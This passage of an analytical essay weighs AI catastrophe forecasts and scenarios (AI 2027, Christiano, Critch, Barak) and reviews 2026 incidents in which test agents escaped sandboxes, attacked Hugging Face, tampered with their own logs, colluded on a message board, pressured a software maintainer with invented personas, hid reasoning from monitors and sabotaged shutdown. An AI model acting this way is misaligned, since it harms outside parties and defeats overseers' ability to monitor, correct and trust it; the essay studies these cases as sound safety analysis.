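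Anthropic replies that how it assesses risks has to change as new evidence emerges, and that it's difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed CB-1. It has a point, because once a model passes nearly every test, a company has to either use its judgement or treat every later model as dangerous. Anthropic has chosen the second, more cautious option for CB-1. But for its thresholds on AI systems that speed up AI research, thezvi complains that the models have become too capable for the tests and that the company is "going on vibes". A threshold is much less useful if the people who would have to act when it is crossed also decide, case by case, whether it has been crossed.

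Outside testers can help, though they usually examine only part of the question. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release to see whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. METR stated that it had not tried to check whether Anthropic complied with any of its thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. METR let Anthropic review and edit the summary, then approved the final text itself.

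A deeper problem is that testers can look only for abilities that someone has put in a scenario. A model could be harmless on every virology test and still help somebody with a route that nobody had listed, just as a fault tree can be missing a branch. To reduce this problem, the EU's code asks signatories to look for other systemic risks and to include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected abilities. Carpenter and colleagues would pay people to imagine more disasters. Neither approach can show that the list is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight claims in support of its assessment of the danger from misaligned models. The claim that the company's threat modelling is sufficient may be the hardest of these to test.

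A biological threshold also does not measure whether people can control the model. Anthropic assesses misalignment separately, under a threat model covering AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and hide what they are doing. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. When it released Mythos 5.1 the following month, it made the same judgement on biological weapons as it had for the previous Mythos model.

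The tests depend on control, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. Anthropic ran many of its biological tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without its training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions, and its monitoring found no cases of the model deliberately doing badly. But a model that could hide its abilities well enough would produce the same evidence as one that didn't have them, and more detail about pathogens wouldn't help testers tell the two apart.

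## Written forecasts, planning exercises and expert surveys

A developer can test a model for one dangerous ability without predicting when such a model will arrive or how governments will respond. Other researchers have tried to write down the whole course of events, sometimes month by month. These accounts serve different purposes, though readers tend to argue about all of them as if they were predictions.

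A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and a good forecast turns out to be accurate. Events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen about a fifth of the time. An illustrative story only has to show how something could happen. Even a very unlikely story can be worth reading if its steps are believable and it makes readers think of something they had missed. A planning scenario is one of several possible futures that people use to test a plan. It is useful if it exposes a weakness in the plan, even if that future never happens.

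These standards can conflict. Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, gave an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, a writer who always picks the most likely development will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. The resulting story is calmer than a typical future would be.

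### Planning for several futures

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, recommends scenario planning to people who work on AI policy, mainly because forecasters have done poorly on AI. One analysis found that participants in a 2019 AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, although another analysis of different questions found better results. In a later tournament on threats to human survival, experts and skilled general forecasters debated for months and still disagreed about the danger from AI.

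A planner picks the uncertainties that matter most to a decision, gives each a few possible values, and combines the values into scenarios. Convergence Analysis combines three dates for AGI (in about five years, in about 20, or no time soon) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. The planner then asks how each strategy would do in all nine. Considering the uncertainties together can change the planner's conclusions. Somebody who knew that AI would be easy to make safe might want it sooner, even though a late arrival seems safer when timing is considered alone.

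The method also suits the choice between studying control and studying routes to disaster. This invented example has two uncertainties: whether researchers can learn to control advanced AI in time, and whether an attacker can easily switch from a blocked route to a new one. The figures are the share of total risk that each strategy would remove.

| Strategy | Control achievable, switching hard | Control achievable, switching easy | Control out of reach, switching hard | Control out of reach, switching easy |
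|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on control | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Screening of DNA orders | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Reserves of food and power, faster detection of disease | 25% | 15% | 25% | 15% |

If the four futures are equally likely, research on control removes 27.5% of the risk on average, compared with 17.5% for screening and 20% for reserves and detection. But research on control removes almost none of the risk in two of the futures, while reserves and detection remove at least 15% in all four. A planner who had no idea how likely each future was might reasonably choose reserves and detection.

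The table also shows that, if switching is as likely to be easy as hard, research on control beats the reserves on average whenever control has more than a one in three chance of being achievable. The planner therefore most needs to find out whether that chance is above or below a third, and doesn't need a precise estimate. Convergence Analysis makes the more general point that planners can use scenarios to identify the questions worth forecasting.

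But the number of possible futures grows quickly as planners add uncertainties. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well EU competition law would work as AI develops, chose five uncertainties with 486 possible combinations, and ended up examining the uncertainties mostly one at a time. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 uncertainties, which gave more than 15 million combinations. They used a computer and experts' forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, which therefore depend on the kind of expert judgement that planners had hoped to rely on less.

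Experiments on whether scenarios improve decisions have had mixed results. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that people who worked through a scenario exercise were less swayed by the wording of a business decision. But when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine a country's possible futures in detail, they gave so many of them a good chance that the probabilities added up to well over 100%. A vivid story about Poland similarly raised the estimates of the forecasters in Istanbul. It would be far harder to test whether a government that plans with scenarios makes better decisions over a decade, because nobody can see what it would have decided without them.

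### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. Lifland wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and two others, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it livelier. They worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They say they aimed to predict accurately, and they picked 2027 because they thought it the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

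In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its systems early in 2027. By March, OpenBrain has AI that can do the work of the best human coders, and by December it has a superintelligence. Between those dates it develops Agent-4, which has different goals from the company's and secretly sabotages research that might expose it. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety tasks, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Someone leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

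The writers finished the "race" ending first because they found it most plausible. In this ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor that serves Agent-4. Company leaders and then the government come to rely on AI for nearly all their decisions, and robot factories multiply through 2028 and 2029. The United States and China agree to run a joint AI, not knowing that both countries' systems are misaligned. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

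In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of system, which turns out to be aligned. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months. They gave up because they couldn't find a way for world politics to allow enough time that seemed realistic.

The argument hardly depends on the biological weapon. Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, more than two years before the attack, and regards the outcome as overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned systems that run everything. If the weapon couldn't work, the story's ending would have to change, but the people in it would still have lost control permanently. Lifland also thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, since it could keep people alive using few of its resources.

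Other practical details matter more. The AI waits until 2030 to be sure it can run its factories and power stations without people, which is one of the four abilities on RAND's list. Agent-4 also never tries to escape. A few companies own most advanced chips, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the systems still inside those companies, and people might catch it. A system that stays gains the company's trust, and later the government's. In the crucial steps, people decide to hand over power, which a study of weapons and pathogens like RAND's wouldn't cover.

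*AI 2027* accepts that describing a superhuman AI's plans is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It describes them anyway, on the grounds that simply declaring that the AI would find a way to win would lose much of the project's value. This responds directly to Yudkowsky's argument, and it is a good, though limited, answer because anyone who disagrees with the scenario can say in which month it goes wrong, while a sceptic can only accept or reject the general claim that a superintelligence would win.

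Because the scenario is so detailed, the exact story is almost certainly false. Lifland recalls giving the particular goals the AI develops only about a 10% or 20% chance. Another important detail is that one company is well ahead of its American rivals. By contrast, in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two competitors only a month behind it. Lifland thinks several misaligned systems could probably cooperate, but he isn't sure, because it would depend on how similar their goals were.

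### Checking the forecast against events

Kokotajlo had already written a shorter scenario in 2021, covering the next five years. In it he foresaw American controls on exports of AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that he expected the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

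AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the newer story with reality. The writers estimated the pace of progress on each measure and found that, overall, the world had moved about 65% as fast as the story. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The writers had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which measures coding ability on real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. However, they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they now estimate a lead of two months at most.

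The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the writers averaged within each category first. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The writers had also published a graph that contained a mistake. The length of coding task that AI can handle grew at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model implied.

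In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would run from 32 to 49 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The writers expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Their own forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the story appeared, and Lifland told AXRP that it later moved to about 2030. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 up to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

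In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the group had dropped some old predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, where the SWE-bench forecast had done very badly. The group also marked the story's mid-2026 section as more of a miss. In that section, China's government merges the country's AI research into one national effort, and the writers think they would have heard if that had happened.

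The August update also introduced a new way to predict when the automated coder will arrive, and the result depends heavily on a few guesses. The method assumes that AI speeds up a company's programmers by a factor *u*, and that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guesses that *u* is 2 today, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a *u* of 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, or 21 months. If *u* is already 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, it takes 13 months. If *u* is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it takes 44 months.

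The group found it encouraging that two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of coding tasks, gave similar dates. The agreement is less impressive because the same people chose the inputs. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while making their guesses, but they accept that they may have unconsciously leaned towards what they already believed.

These grades can't test the most important part of the scenario, however the group calculates them. Nearly all of them concern how quickly AI improves, which the writers predicted mostly by extending existing trends. The disaster depends on other claims, such as that training will give a system hidden goals, that its makers won't be sure what they have found, and that it can pass those goals on to its successor. Revenue and benchmark scores could have been the same so far even if all these claims were false. Epoch AI's *How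 well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that even people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about when human-level AI will come, because some think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

The group's forecasts will also be harder to prove wrong from now on, because since August they have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible thing to forecast, but if governments or companies slow AI down, its arrival after the forecast date won't count against the group.

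### How other stories differ

In most published takeover stories, people lose control of AI, but the reasons nobody prevents it differ. When one system improves very suddenly, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, the writer barely has to explain why nobody stops it, because people have no time to react. A writer who expects the change to take years has to explain why companies keep using systems that are visibly going wrong.

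Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes two scenarios in which AI leads to disaster. In the first, companies and governments use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as higher profit or less reported crime, instead of what people care about. The results look good and there are few obvious disasters, but people gradually lose their influence over the future without any AI having to seize power. In the second, training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while that serves them, then fail catastrophically together once they are capable enough.

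In Andrew Critch's 2021 story about a "production web", competition contributes more to the disaster than the aims of any one system do. As in gradual disempowerment, companies that hesitate to automate lose business, and in time the automated companies mostly trade with one another. People can see that they are losing control, but the companies are too useful and too influential for regulators to stop.

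| Story | How fast | Who ends up with power | Why people don't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | OpenBrain's AI, later joined with China's | Fear of losing to China, and an AI that hides its goals |
| "What failure looks like", first story | Years | Many systems, without a takeover | AI is profitable and little goes visibly wrong |
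| "What failure looks like", second story | Years, then suddenly | Many systems that seek influence | Strong incentives to use AI despite worsening accidents |
| Production web | Years | Automated companies | Competition and weak regulation |

The differences matter for anyone choosing what to work on. A reliable test for hidden goals would probably prevent the disaster in *AI 2027*, if the committee believed the result. It would do little about Christiano's first story, where systems openly pursue the targets people set for them, or about Critch's production web. A rule that made all companies slow down together would help with the production web, but only if it applied in every country the companies could move to.

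In July 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, reviewed a wider range of bad outcomes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026): misuse, loss of control, a few people taking power, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries. He worries about planning for only one of these, mainly because the cure for one can make another worse. For example, restricting access to the best AI systems would hinder terrorists but help those who still had access dominate everyone else.

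Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story about Sable because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability, but he thinks it has become less likely. He argues that when current models fail, they misread the task or cheat at it rather than secretly pursue an unrelated goal of their own. The kind of failure determines whether AI systems can monitor each other. If five monitors each miss half of all sabotage independently, the chance that all five miss a given act is about 3%. If the monitors are on the saboteur's side, adding more of them doesn't help. *AI 2027* assumes that something close to this collusion will arrive by late 2027, and Barak accepts that he can't rule it out.

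If things go badly, Barak's best guess is a "hot mess" with no single cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack of moderate size. The American government panics and restricts new models, China starts a secret programme of its own, and one side strikes first while it thinks it has a temporary lead. This scenario is believable, and the First World War began in a similarly confused way. But a category for everything without a single cause is bound to look likely, just as the "all other problems" branch of a fault tree would if people judged its probability correctly. It also gives researchers little idea of what to work on. Barak therefore suggests measures that would help in most of his scenarios, such as better technical safety, stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and giving courts, legislators and journalists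 access to good AI so that they can keep watch on governments.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, unlike a written story, participants decide what the characters do, so their choices can surprise the organisers. In Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018, participants play the governments of the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. A facilitator tells them the consequences of their choices.

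Facilitators who reviewed 43 games played over four years saw some patterns repeatedly. Races between the teams made the imagined world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity was very important, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

These patterns are evidence about how people behave under pressure, although players who know it's a game may take risks that a real minister wouldn't. The designers decide beforehand how fast the technology can advance and what a breakthrough does, so the patterns are not evidence about the technology. The accounts of the 43 games also rely on the memories of the people who ran them, who noticed some things more than others.

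The facilitators thought that the games showed participants well how complicated AI policy is. To find out whether participants then did their jobs differently, somebody would have to ask them months later what they had changed, and ask similar people who hadn't played. The clearest example of an exercise affecting later work may be *AI 2027*. Its writers say that the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are about how governments, companies and AI systems would act, and gave them a much better sense of the strategic situation.

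### What researchers consider likely

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the most direct attempt to find out which stories specialists believe. In August 2020, the researchers wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked each person to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause: a single hostile superintelligence, Christiano's two stories, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. A sixth option covered all other scenarios.

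The median answers for the five named scenarios were almost the same, between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" got the highest median, 20%. But respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios a chance of 10% or less. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

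Some of the similarity between the scenarios' average answers may come from the questionnaire. Six equal shares would be about 17% each, and the averages all lay between 15% and 25%, which fits the bias that Fox and Clemen described. But that bias can't explain the disagreement between individuals, which is the more important result.

The survey has other limitations. The sixty people who didn't reply may have had different views. The scenarios could overlap. One reader objected that a question combined the danger of using AI too much with the danger of using it too little, and an author of the survey agreed that the instructions should have been clearer. The survey's authors call the results "signposts". The answers also date from before ChatGPT. Opinions were already changing by then, as 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile superintelligence since entering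 the field.

The answers support spreading research across several scenarios more than concentrating on one. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios about misaligned AI. On this view, perfect alignment would still leave about half of the risk, from war, misuse and other scenarios, most of which nobody had written up. But these are opinions about where the danger lies, and researchers also need to know where their work would make a difference. Clarke and colleagues think the neglected scenarios are worth studying in more detail, but they grant that so much disagreement might mean that progress is difficult.

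In a 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 53 specialists rated 105 research areas for importance and for how much progress they thought possible. Tests of whether models could help with biological and similar weapons came near the top, as did tests for deception and scheming. The specialists thus favoured both work that starts from a particular route to disaster and work on whether people can trust the system at all. However, the group was small for so many areas, and specialists tend to think well of their own subject.

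## Control in tested and deployed systems

AI agents began doing some of the things described in catastrophe scenarios while specialists were still arguing about which scenarios were likely. Most of the well-documented cases come from tests. Sometimes nothing outside the laboratory was at risk, but in 2026 several agents reached real computers because of mistakes or weaknesses in the test setup. Public reports of AI systems defying people in ordinary use describe less serious events.

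In a 2025 laboratory test, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems, warned them that the computer might shut down partway through, and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 model still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. That July, in a widely reported case from ordinary use, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data.

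### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had tried to isolate the test computers. To measure the most that the models could do, it ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for the public. Agents built on two of the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

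OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

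OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few percent took part. But of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. The higher figure is a better measure of how these agents behaved when others invited them to do something forbidden, because an agent that never found the board had no chance to join.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to take part.

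Weeks earlier, in late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, after an alert, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The company took a compromised service offline on 5 July, but the managers in charge didn't understand how the agents were communicating, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

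The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Many of their runs ended early the next day, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI, which was running the agents, noticed nothing until 19 July, when agents attacking its own systems set off an alert. It linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the following day, seven days after that attack had ended. People did detect and stop the attack, but Hugging Face did so before OpenAI knew about it.

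### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's work on cheating and because they tended to help their "peers". In July, before the investigators had finished, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the AI was "just completing a task" and didn't know it was hacking. The transcripts don't support the claim that it didn't know.

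The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test's scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the task, but they expected the scorer to also check how they got them. OpenAI's account places more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online. Both accounts describe reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. OpenAI's scorer never checked how the agents got their answers, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

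Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was only pursuing its own score. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as a separate cause. One agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. A few other agents refused to take part.

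OpenAI found that training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Similar cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype.

At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in some places, in what looked like small tests. The aim was to fool the automated scorer. The agents wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning before acting, and the investigators found no case of an agent stating an intent to fool people. But anyone investigating an AI system depends on such records, so the tampering matters even if it is aimed only at a scorer.

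The investigation was limited because OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential material, and because the researchers had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. They admit they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but they stand by its conclusions. Nobody asked them to find out whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is what someone worried about catastrophe would most want to know.

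### Three breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own past cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models broke into the systems of three organisations in 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had known about the break-ins.

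In these misconfigured tests, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests, it did have access. When Claude came across real computers, it mostly assumed they were part of the exercise.

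Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It eventually recognised that the systems were real in every run, but never stopped for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. It had realised that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
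- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That reasonably describes most of what happened, since a model that is told its target is simulated can't be blamed much for attacking it. It fits Opus 4.7 less well. In two of the four runs, the model argued that the real company must be part of the exercise, a conclusion that would let it follow its instructions to break in.

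Anthropic points out that only the newest model stopped by itself, which might mean that more advanced models behave better. It says it would need more tests to be confident, and three models in three different situations are very little evidence.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

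In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then invented several people to pressure one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

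The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name fits because AISI thinks the agent did all this to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

The rate of about 8% (10 runs out of 122) doesn't show how often AI agents misbehave in general, because AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and had asked them to break into something. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task, although other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

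The figure is also an average that depends heavily on which models AISI tested. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

Even for this mix, 122 runs is a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4.5% to 14%, but it assumes the runs were independent. They weren't, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others to use, and later agents found them.

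Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate. But Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, across many kinds of tests, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action in a single exercise. Neither rate measures how AI agents behave in everyday use, such as booking a flight.

The three cases differ most in what people had intended and how long they took to notice:

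| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the restrictions | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team |
| Time before the organisation running the test knew | 9 days after the break-in | About 3 months for the earliest case | 3 days |

### From tests to ordinary use

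After the attack, OpenAI repeated the cybersecurity test with the instructions and software that surround its models in public products. It found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than 100-fold, which is its best evidence about ordinary use. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

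This is encouraging, but a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a product that people use constantly. Suppose AISI's 8% fell to 0.08%, and a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day. The company would still have about 800 incidents daily. The real number would presumably be far lower, since most customers don't give an agent an impossible hacking problem and tell it to keep trying.

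OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they should be better at detecting it than the next one. The monitors also work only while models reveal their plans in their reasoning. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. It also often recognises that it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

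Despite this, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the model's October release because, in internal tests, it sometimes exceeded its permissions and didn't accurately report what it had done. A newer model can therefore be harder to control than its predecessor, which counts against the hope Anthropic drew from its three incidents.

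The same training may have made GPT-6.1 Astra both more useful and less obedient. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had become less likely to leave tasks unfinished. Persistence makes an agent more helpful than one that stops at every obstacle to ask permission, but an agent that never stops will eventually do something its user would have forbidden. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was still difficult to find.

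The decision is an example of control working at the company level, because people tested a model, disliked the result and didn't release it. But it applied only to the release, and the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack did its damage without ever being released. In September, another OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training, and the company paused all work in which its most capable models used tools.

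### How much the incidents prove

A sceptic can accept all these facts and still think they have little to do with human extinction. People told AI systems to hack, turned off the safeguards and left weaknesses in the tests. The systems hacked the wrong targets and did limited damage. OpenAI calls the behaviour an outlier caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. On this reading, companies need better computer security, and they already know roughly how to provide it.

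I don't think this reading can be dismissed, since every fact in it is true.

It explains the Anthropic cases well but the Hugging Face attack less well, because hundreds of agents understood that the attack was out of bounds and carried on. Better security would have contained the agents, but it wouldn't have changed what they were willing to do.

The incidents were also far from a loss of control. OpenAI's agents had escaped its limits, but they still ran on its computers, and people could shut them down once they knew what was happening. The shutdown took time, however. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the prototype's family of models, then found another version on 29 July. Of the four abilities that RAND thought an AI would need to cause extinction, these agents showed only a weak form of persuasion and concealment. They had no goal of killing anyone, no control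 over weapons or factories, and no way to keep running without people.

None of these systems was a superintelligence, and it isn't obvious what we can learn from them about one. A more capable system might understand its instructions better and stop sooner, or it might hide its reasoning and never set off an alarm.

The developers' own ratings don't settle the matter. Even after these incidents, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", but that rating concerns the model's skill at cyberattacks, not the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own precautions were good enough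 that it didn't need to slow down.

### What earlier scenarios had described

Researchers had described many of these behaviors in advance. About a decade ago, OpenAI published an example of reward hacking in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead illustrates why a system might seek whatever helps it finish a task. The agents in July collected passwords and access for much the same reason. In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story, an AI with an internet connection persuades a stranger to help it. Mythos 5 tried something similar with the software maintainer and failed.

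Alex, the system imagined in Cotra's 2022 essay, is preoccupied with its grader, as the real agents were. But Alex hides its intentions from people, while the agents wrote theirs down. Cotra, who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

The incidents fit Barak's view that current models cheat at their tasks or misread them. They look less like *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 patiently conceals lasting goals of its own. But Barak also argued that AI systems could monitor one another as long as they didn't collude, and these agents cooperated with unfamiliar agents that had different tasks, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Anyone planning to use one model to monitor another has to consider whether the monitor would cooperate with the model it is monitoring.

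A broken test question and a message board mattered a great deal in July. None of the scenarios discussed here begins with them, and a writer trying to predict the next catastrophe would have had little reason to include them. Nobody would have needed to predict these details to ask whether the agents could leave their test environment, talk to each other or ignore an instruction.

OpenAI had isolated its test computers and built monitors that read models' reasoning. It already used those monitors on many training runs but hadn't turned them on for these tests. Its strongest safeguards protected its public products, which makes sense if a criminal asks a chatbot for help but leaves a gap if the danger comes from a prototype inside the company. AISI had considered the risk of giving agents internet access and accepted it for earlier models, but didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models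 improved.

The public reports don't show whether any of these precautions came from a particular scenario, but they do show that people acted much faster after a real event. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real systems since April. The company started looking because of what had happened at OpenAI, and it found the break-ins within two days.
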